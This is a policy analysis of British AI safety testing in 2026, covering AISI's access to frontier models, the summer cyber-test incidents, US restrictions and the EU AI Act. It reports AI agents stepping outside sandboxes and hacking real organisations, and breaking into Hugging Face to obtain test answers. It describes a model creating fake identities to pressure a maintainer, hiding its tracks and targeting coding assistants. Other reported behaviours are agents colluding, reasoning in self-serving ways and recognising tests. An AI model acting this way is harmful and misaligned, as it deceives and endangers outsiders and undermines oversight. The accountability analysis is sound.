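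Access can be short or incomplete to varying degrees, and outsiders can seldom judge this while the terms are private. Maynard and Narayan's disagreement over whether AISI had fully tested the latest models was about this kind of failure. A law would need to define a complete test, including, as eWEEK points out, whether AISI tests only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection. A model that can do little harm by answering questions may be able to do much more once it can act on a company's network.

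If AISI finds a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, the testing has worked. More time, better access or a law that only required companies to submit their models would make no difference. Britain could still meet Narayan's July measure of success, being the best place in the world for testing, even if this happened. Going by AISI's record, a law that blocked every model with a known weakness would block them all, so someone would have to decide quickly which dangers justify delaying a launch.

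Harm despite testing comes closest to Sandle's phrase about protecting the public, but it is also the hardest to trace to a cause. If criminals used several AI models to shut down a hospital's computers, AISI might have missed something in one of them, the developer might have ignored a warning, or the hospital might have left a known flaw unrepaired. The incidents of summer 2026 are hard to classify because the agents broke into real systems during the tests, not while customers were using the agents.

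Waiting for harm would also make the government act late. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, raised this problem in 2024, when the Conservative government said it was open to legislating later. He told PoliticsHome that making a law depend on the industry's behaviour was not enough, because passing one would take "a year or longer". Labour then spent two years without publishing a draft. If the government started only after a disaster, the developer would probably replace the model responsible before the bill was written.

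## The testing incidents of July and August 2026

When Narayan spoke to Reuters on 3 August, AISI had known for six days that AI agents in one of its own tests had tried to deceive and attack real people. AISI told the public the next day. The National Cyber Security Centre had heard about it on 28 July, according to Out-Law, so the minister responsible for AISI probably knew as well. Readers of the interview could only connect Narayan's defence of testing with the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July, because AISI's own incident was not yet public.

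### What happened at AISI

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with one it already used. It put seven models through 122 runs on the two ranges, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each run an agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Most agents stayed inside the exercise, but in ten runs agents used the live internet to act against people and organisations outside it.

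AISI counted 19 of these unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. AISI traced them mainly to a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes but a human maintainer has to approve each one. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful code. Mythos 5 had mistaken two real developers for targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records,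 according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Some agents also helped each other, although AISI had set them to work independently. One left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. This makes the figure of ten runs harder to interpret, because some later agents built on an earlier one's work.

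None of the serious attempts worked. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI said some actions had a limited real-world effect, but it found no resulting harm. It also admitted that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding before alert people stopped them, and that no technical barrier would have done so.

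AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within about an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The alert came on the fourth day of the activity, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.

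### What AISI got wrong

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Both choices were common in this kind of test. AISI said it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

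The dates make this admission more serious. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a cyber test. The same day, AISI published a finding on its blog that models had cheated in all of AISI's cyber evaluations. Four days later, AISI's agents began acting against real people while their internet access was still open. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it would not have needed to develop new ones.

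Faulty instructions from AISI also contributed. In a number of runs, they made the task seem impossible to solve without going beyond the exercise. AISI thinks a nearly impossible task pushes models towards more extreme methods, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

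Some outside experts mostly blamed the people who set the test. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier praised AISI for publishing its exact instructions, which he said OpenAI and Anthropic had not done. After reading them, he thought the models had found loopholes in the rules but had not broken any. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She said that talk of AI "going rogue" could hide the human decisions behind the incident.

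They are right about the instructions, but AISI's later experiments suggest that clearer ones would not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added facts to that summary which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

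After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. That instruction was weaker than an order from the person in charge because it appeared only in the model's notes, but a human tester who correctly described the harm and then carried on would still soon be dismissed.

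Other models had the same problem. Of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues compared in this way, six often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked, but the researchers suspected this was partly because it recognised that it might be in a test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too aware that the situation was simulated.

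It is unclear what Mythos 5 believed was real during the original incident. It often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because it found a file meant for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers often use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues described this as possible "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task.

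### A two-month repair and an unfinished review

In August, AISI promised to tighten control of internet access, monitor tests as they run, and design the tests better, including by checking that the agent can solve the task in the intended way. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests in the meantime. By 1 October it had made the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

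For about two months, then, Britain could not fully do the kind of testing Narayan was defending. The stricter conditions may also make the results less realistic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Criminals who use these models will have that access. AISI can give an agent access to a few approved sites or build a copy of part of the internet. Both options take more work than an open connection, and models' behaviour in a copy will reveal less as they get better at recognising simulations.

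In August AISI also said that it planned an independent review by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates AI models, and that the two were still settling the review's scope. By the time AISI published its investigation of Mythos 5 in the autumn, it was sharing records of the runs with METR. METR does not appear to have published its findings, so the main accounts of the incident so far come from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which built the model. Neither is neutral, though both have been fairly critical of themselves.

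### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, reported a break-in that involved AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests.

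OpenAI had not given these models open internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install programs, and exploited it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain solutions to the test. OpenAI said that its own security team had noticed the activity and that Hugging Face's team had detected and stopped it. OpenAI gave no date for its discovery, so its announcement does not show which team noticed first.

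The outside review of this incident was quicker. OpenAI brought in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, and METR published a brief investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had not mentioned the message board or the number of agents in its first announcement.

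OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin a review of its cyber tests on 23 July, and it stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, that it had checked 141,006 runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that helped run the tests.

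In the case with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It then used what it gained to get into a security company. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later reran that case from different points and found that the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

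Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In August the company found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning that the set-up around the models was mostly to blame. After investigating further, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified going on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The company deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but a government that had relied on the July report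 would have had too favourable a view of the models for the next several weeks.

### Whether British law required a report

In her House of Commons letter of 4 September, Onwurah also asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to incidents like OpenAI's and whether he thought them adequate. She asked what the incident meant for Britain's approach to AI safety, and how confident the government was that developers tested their models thoroughly before release. She requested a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. No reply appears to be public.

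Surprisingly, Onwurah's letter asked about OpenAI and Hugging Face but not about AISI's incident, although AISI had published its own report a month earlier. AISI's incident was the one for which a British minister was directly responsible, and he could have answered questions about it without relying on an American company. The rest of the letter concerned Matt Clifford, Starmer's former AI adviser, who had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research.

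Narayan's statement to Parliament three days later comes closest to an answer. In it, he did not announce a requirement for developers to report accidents in their tests.

Britain does not appear to have had a law written for such accidents, though general laws might apply to some of them. Data protection law, for instance, may require an organisation to tell the regulator if someone breaks in and takes personal data. That duty falls mainly on the organisation holding the data, which in these cases was the victim. Whether the duty applied would also depend on whose data the models had reached and where the organisation operated, and Anthropic did not name the organisations. The law would be even harder to apply to AISI's incident, because the serious attempts failed.

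The government plans to require reports of serious cyber incidents in some sectors. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions*, Narayan said the reporting thresholds under a bill then before Parliament would differ between sectors, and the government would work them out with the organisations and regulators in each one. This makes sense for a power company, whose regulator knows what a serious failure looks like, but a company testing an unreleased AI model has no such regulator in Britain. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

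A duty to report would have made some difference. Hugging Face's announcement led to OpenAI's, which in turn led Anthropic to check its records, and each step depended on a company choosing to act. Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews, but nobody in the British government could make them do so. However, a law that required companies to report incidents within days of discovery would not have brought the January incident to light before August, because Anthropic did not know about it until then. To catch such cases, a law would also have to make developers keep records of their tests and check them.

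### Are the incidents a reason to keep testing?

In its August report, AISI called the incident "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and argued that testers should find such behaviour before companies widely deploy more capable models. This has become a common defence of testing, and it is partly right. Other developers now know to check whether an agent will deceive people, without being told to, in order to finish a task. As AISI pointed out, such deception had been largely theoretical until recently.

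The best evidence for the argument came later, when AISI built a new evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, each of which tempts a model to attack someone outside the exercise. On 28 September, AISI reported on its blog that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The simulations put nobody outside the laboratory at risk. If AISI had run such simulations before July, it might have discovered much of what the incident revealed without involving a stranger's software project.

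The July test itself is less reassuring. AISI described it as a controlled evaluation, but agents contacted real people, who had not agreed to take part, over several days before anyone stopped them. Some of the danger came from the testing conditions. Anthropic said in its report on its own incidents that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did. Testers have good reason to remove safeguards, because criminals will try to get around them, but the testers are then responsible for containing a model more dangerous than those the public can use.

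AISI ran these tests after Anthropic had launched Mythos 5. It had also examined the model before launch, in what Maynard called a "compressed testing window", yet wrote in August that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. Anthropic said its own pre-release checks had not indicated such serious problems either. More time with the model might have helped, since AISI saw the behaviour in only nine of 43 runs and a short test could easily miss it. But the testers also had to think of looking for it, and Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

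Discovering a danger also does not ensure that anyone acts on it. When OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, it cited AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long and complex cyber operations. OpenAI's containment failed even though the test results were sound.

Narayan's view that existing best practice would have prevented the incidents is convincing for Anthropic, whose models got online through a mistake in the set-up, and for AISI, which had left the connection open. It is less convincing for OpenAI, whose models got out through a previously unknown flaw, although better monitoring might have stopped them before they reached Hugging Face. His view also raises a problem for the voluntary approach because, if he is right, two of the world's leading AI companies and the government's own laboratory all failed to follow best practice.

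Narayan continued to argue for stronger defences in the autumn and said the risks had grown, according to Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. In October he warned that Britain's cyber defences were likely to be breached and wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents, according to Collins (2026), in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. In both remarks he assumed that testing would miss some dangerous behaviour, though neither was an argument against testing.

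The incidents do not settle whether testing should be voluntary or compulsory. AISI already had Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with their filters switched off, because the companies had agreed to provide them. A law requiring the companies to hand over the same models would have led to the same test on the same open connection. If the law had brought in more models before AISI improved its security, it could have caused more incidents.

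Supporters of the voluntary system can point out that Anthropic and AISI then shared their findings and agreed terms for a few researchers on each side to read the full records. Companies under a legal duty might have been more guarded. But both developers had strong reasons to cooperate that summer, when their models were in the news for breaking into other people's systems. It is harder to know how they would behave over an incident nobody outside the company had noticed.

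The incidents are a stronger argument for regulating how developers and AISI run their tests than for requiring developers to submit models for testing. Rules could set minimum standards for containment and monitoring, but they would have to apply well before a model's release. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI said it never intended to release. A law that only required testing before release would not have covered it.

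## The Anthropic model released without British testing in September 2026

AISI had access to the models that attacked outsiders in its July tests, but on 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a successor to one of them, without giving it to AISI first. Four weeks earlier, Narayan had told Reuters that AISI had early access to almost every frontier model from a Western company.

### One model under two names

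Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 alongside Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document it published that day, says the two models have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks some work in biology and cyber security. Mythos 5.1 allows more of that work, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

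Anthropic's own assessment of the model covered the abilities AISI exists to measure. Anthropic described the model as its most capable, with the strongest overall hacking ability of any it had released. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The model was also unusually good at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor.

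AISI had a further reason to want to test Mythos 5.1, because Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the attacks in its July tests. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. It was also assessing its own model, a few weeks after admitting that it had judged the previous one too favourably.

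Other outsiders did test the model. METR examined how well it could do AI research. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, describes attacks on Fable 5.1's safeguards by three other groups, including Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. 10a Labs ran 6,700 prompts and also found none. This is decent evidence that the safeguards were strong. However, these testers reported to Anthropic, whereas AISI also passes what it learns to Britain's security agencies.

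### How Parliament found out

The Financial Times first reported this about a week after the launch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper said that Anthropic had given the model to comparable American organisations and that no major model had previously been released without AISI testing. That last claim is too broad, given how few models AISI saw in its first months. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* claimed more narrowly that this was a first for Anthropic's models.

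Six days after the launch, Liam Byrne, whose committee had questioned Narayan in July about AISI's access, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete. In the letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), he complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. He did not mention Mythos 5.1, probably because he did not know about it.

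Ministers had long declined to disclose which models AISI was testing. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. Outsiders therefore learn that a developer has refused access only if someone discloses it.

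Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that De Zoete later acknowledged the lack of access in a letter. He told Byrne's committee that nobody outside the United States had seen the model before its release, and that AISI could still study it afterwards.

His first point is a fair answer to anyone who thought Anthropic had singled Britain out. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, still did not have Mythos 5.1 either, and had begun testing the older Mythos 5 only on 10 September, after months of talks. But for Mythos 5.1, the voluntary system gave Britain none of the advantage over other countries that Narayan had claimed.

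### How American policy decides what Britain sees

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 looked fairly mild. It said its voluntary 30-day pre-release review process would not become a licensing regime. Later that month, OpenAI executives said in a briefing that no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

By then the US government had already used a compulsory power. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5" by foreign nationals, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. Four days later a member of the House of Lords said, in a debate reported by Westminster Brief, that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes.

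On 26 June the government relaxed the order to let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

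The White House asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners because both sides considered the model about as capable as Mythos, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw two products.

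By July the White House was also deciding which organisations could use the restricted models, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC. Companies had previously made that choice themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disagreed, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported. On 4 August officials met technology companies to finalise a review process for closed models, whose files developers do not release. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether officials would ever publish the details. A month later the details were still unpublished, and American groups on the left and right were asking for them, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported.

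This worried other governments too. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) cites the head of South Korea's institute, who said that delegates from national AI safety institutes met in Seoul in July and asked for earlier access to relevant American information before Washington imposed restrictions again.

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg the next day.

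On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request and that companies could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, but their figure is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing 40 days before the reversal became public.

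### Why Anthropic left AISI out

Anthropic did not give a reason when the news broke. The closest it had come to one was saying in its launch announcement, quoted by Stan, that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It added that it was working with the American government to include more partners, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible.

The White House request is the most likely explanation. An American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", which would include Mythos 5.1, and Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. But the request does not explain why AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, within days of the Mythos 5.1 launch. OpenAI also gave Astra to ENISA, a European Commission spokesperson told MLex. AISI had also seen Mythos 5 before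 its release, and Ticong asks why the newer version was different.

The two cases are consistent if Washington wanted its review to come first but did not insist that it be the only one. Once the American review was over, a company could then let AISI test its model or launch it straight away. On this reading, the White House caused the delay and Anthropic chose not to wait, but neither has confirmed it.

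The summer's incidents may also have contributed. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations, and AISI's pause on its own highest-risk tests was still in force, so AISI could not have run its full set of hacking tests before the launch even with access to the model. But these pauses do not explain why American organisations had access, or why AISI could not have tested the model's knowledge of biology.

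Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected this to happen again, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He wrote that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", The Next Web reported. The October reversal suggests his forecast was too firm, but his description of Washington's attitude fits everything Washington had done since June.

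### What testing after release can do

De Zoete's second point, that AISI could still study the model, is stronger than it may sound because Anthropic runs its models on its own servers and can tighten the filters whenever a tester finds a gap. It can even withdraw a model worldwide, as it did in June. The developer of an open model can't do either to copies that people have already downloaded.

AISI's own record of useful work on models after launch supports him. Its most important discovery of the summer came from tests on models already in use, and its follow-up investigation included Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September.

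AISI still needed Anthropic's help to study Mythos 5.1 properly. It could use Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model, as an ordinary customer. But when Fable 5.1's filters detect a risky request, they can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic found that this made Fable 5.1's results on cyber tasks almost identical to those of Opus 4.8. A customer testing the new model's hacking ability would therefore mostly be measuring the old one. To measure the new model's own ability, AISI would need Anthropic to switch the filters off or provide Mythos 5.1.

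Testers who arrive late also miss the period when a developer is still building its safeguards. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, including versions it did not offer to the public, along with internal security information. The researchers attacked early safeguards, and Anthropic changed them in response to the findings, Ticong reports. AISI can still find the same flaws after a launch, but someone else may have found them first. The red team needed six hours to break OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. If Fable 5.1 could be broken as quickly, a criminal could have done so on the afternoon of 1 September.

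When testing is late, the National Cyber Security Centre also gets no advance warning. This mattered less for Mythos 5.1 than it would have for an unrestricted model, because only vetted users could use its full abilities directly. The public relied on Fable 5.1's safeguards for protection from users who had not been vetted, and AISI had not said whether it had tested those safeguards either.

### The record of access

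The table compares Mythos 5.1 with other models for which some public information exists. It leaves out xAI and Meta because Narayan would not say in January whether AISI had received their models.

| Model | Release | What AISI could test |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models up to spring 2024 | Various | One model before release |
| Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind) | Late 2025 | Tested before release |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026, restricted | Tested; findings published six days after the announcement |
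| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | First half of 2026 | Tested, but final configuration not verified, according to Charlie Maynard MP |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Tested before release in a "compressed" period with interim results, according to Maynard |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September 2026, restricted | Not tested before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September 2026 | Tested before release |
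| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic); GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly withheld before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Autumn 2026 | Tested |

The entry for 22 September is the least certain. Kelly linked the White House request to the three models launched that day and counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Stan, writing the same day about the same Politico report, named only Mythos 5.1 as withheld by Anthropic. If Kelly was right, two companies released four models without British testing in September, and OpenAI had stopped cooperating within three weeks of letting AISI test GPT-6 Astra.

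Access improved greatly after 2024, and AISI's work on Mythos Preview was probably the high point. In AISI's April evaluation, the model was the first to finish the 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web. Narayan disputed Maynard's account of GPT-5.5 and the June models, but if Maynard was right, the trouble in 2026 began before Anthropic withheld anything.

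GPT-6.2 Astra shows that AISI's work with OpenAI continued after the White House's September request. It is weak evidence that the arrangement will last, because the October reversal allowed American companies to cooperate but did not require them to, and the White House could make the same request before the next launch.

### Whether this met the minister's condition

If failure means that AISI does not get a frontier model before its release, voluntary testing failed on 1 September. Narayan's "almost" in August allowed for an exception, but this exception was Anthropic's most capable model, and in July he had named Anthropic to MPs as one of three companies that proved the system worked.

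The other meanings of failure fit less well. The complaint about short or incomplete access applies to the models before Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not have ignored a British warning about Mythos 5.1, because AISI had no chance to give one before the launch. No serious harm appears to have followed from the missed test, although harm would be hard to trace to a test that never took place. Ministers who cared about access could therefore hardly say that the system had not yet failed, though those who cared only about harm to the public could.

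A law requiring companies to submit their models for testing would have helped only if its drafters had foreseen a case like this. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty covering models sold in Britain might not have applied to it. That duty would have applied to Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, if the law covered the underlying model as well as the filtered product. Anthropic would still have had to choose between a British legal duty and a White House request. It might have used the law to press Washington for a quicker review, or kept Fable 5.1 out of Britain.

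Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent", partly because he thought AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart, which the White House had put first.

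The government's public response was much milder. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with industry, "including Anthropic", and pointed to its testing of GPT-6 Astra, The Next Web reported. Privately, officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, according to the Financial Times. The difference is understandable, since AISI needed Anthropic's goodwill to test the next model and might have lost access to that one too after a public quarrel.

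Narayan did not say that his condition had been met, either in his statement to Parliament six days after the launch or in his letter to Byrne on 23 September, two weeks after the case became public.

*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and call for international regulation when the White House gave way in October. An international agreement could commit Washington to let allies test American models, which a British law cannot do, but it would need the consent of the administration that had just asked companies to withhold them.

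## What the EU AI Act requires of the same models

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, two weeks after the King's Speech that set out Labour's own plan for frontier developers, and its rules have applied in stages since then. Some coverage in summer 2026 suggested that the Act was only then taking effect. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, by Foo for Reuters, said that the law "kicks in on August 2".

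The Act's first rules, which banned a few harmful practices, took effect in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). These duties were binding from that date, but for the first year the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not punish developers that failed to meet them.

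It gained that power on 2 August 2026, the day before Narayan spoke to Reuters. The Commission can now investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, does this work. New transparency rules began to apply on the same day. Chatbots must now tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must carry labels, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These rules affect many more companies, but they have little bearing on what AISI tests for, such as whether a chatbot can explain how to make anthrax.

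Many other businesses had been preparing for the Act's duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

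The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, which depend on what a system is for, but it did not change the dates for the frontier model rules, which depend on what a model can do.

### How a model comes under the strictest rules

The Act's heaviest duties for model developers apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the current legal text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. A recital (an explanatory note to the law) in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve.

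Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act also uses a number that a company can estimate in advance. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums that computers do. That is ten trillion trillion of them. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for every weight in the model and every token of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. By that rule, a model with 100 billion weights crosses the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

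6 × 10^11 weights × 1.7 × 10^13 tokens ≈ 10^25 operations

Here the first term already includes the factor of six. The figure measures how much computing went into training a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, so a capable model might fall below the threshold. Under the Act, the Commission can add such a model to the category, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

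The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original text of the Act, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in detail, so this notice will often be due months before release. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

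### What the developer must do

The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of open models are exempt from some of these requirements, unless their model poses systemic risk.

A developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties under Article 55:

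- It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, the kind of work that AISI's red team does.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use.
- It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible ways to put them right.
- It must protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against attack.

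These risks are much the same as those AISI studies. The Commission's August announcement lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. It also lists threats to fundamental rights, which are a smaller part of AISI's work.

The first duty is closest to AISI's work, but the developer carries out or arranges the evaluation. Article 55 does not require the company to give the model to a public laboratory before release, and the Act does not require the Commission to approve the release. The AI Office may therefore start with only the developer's own account of how dangerous its model is.

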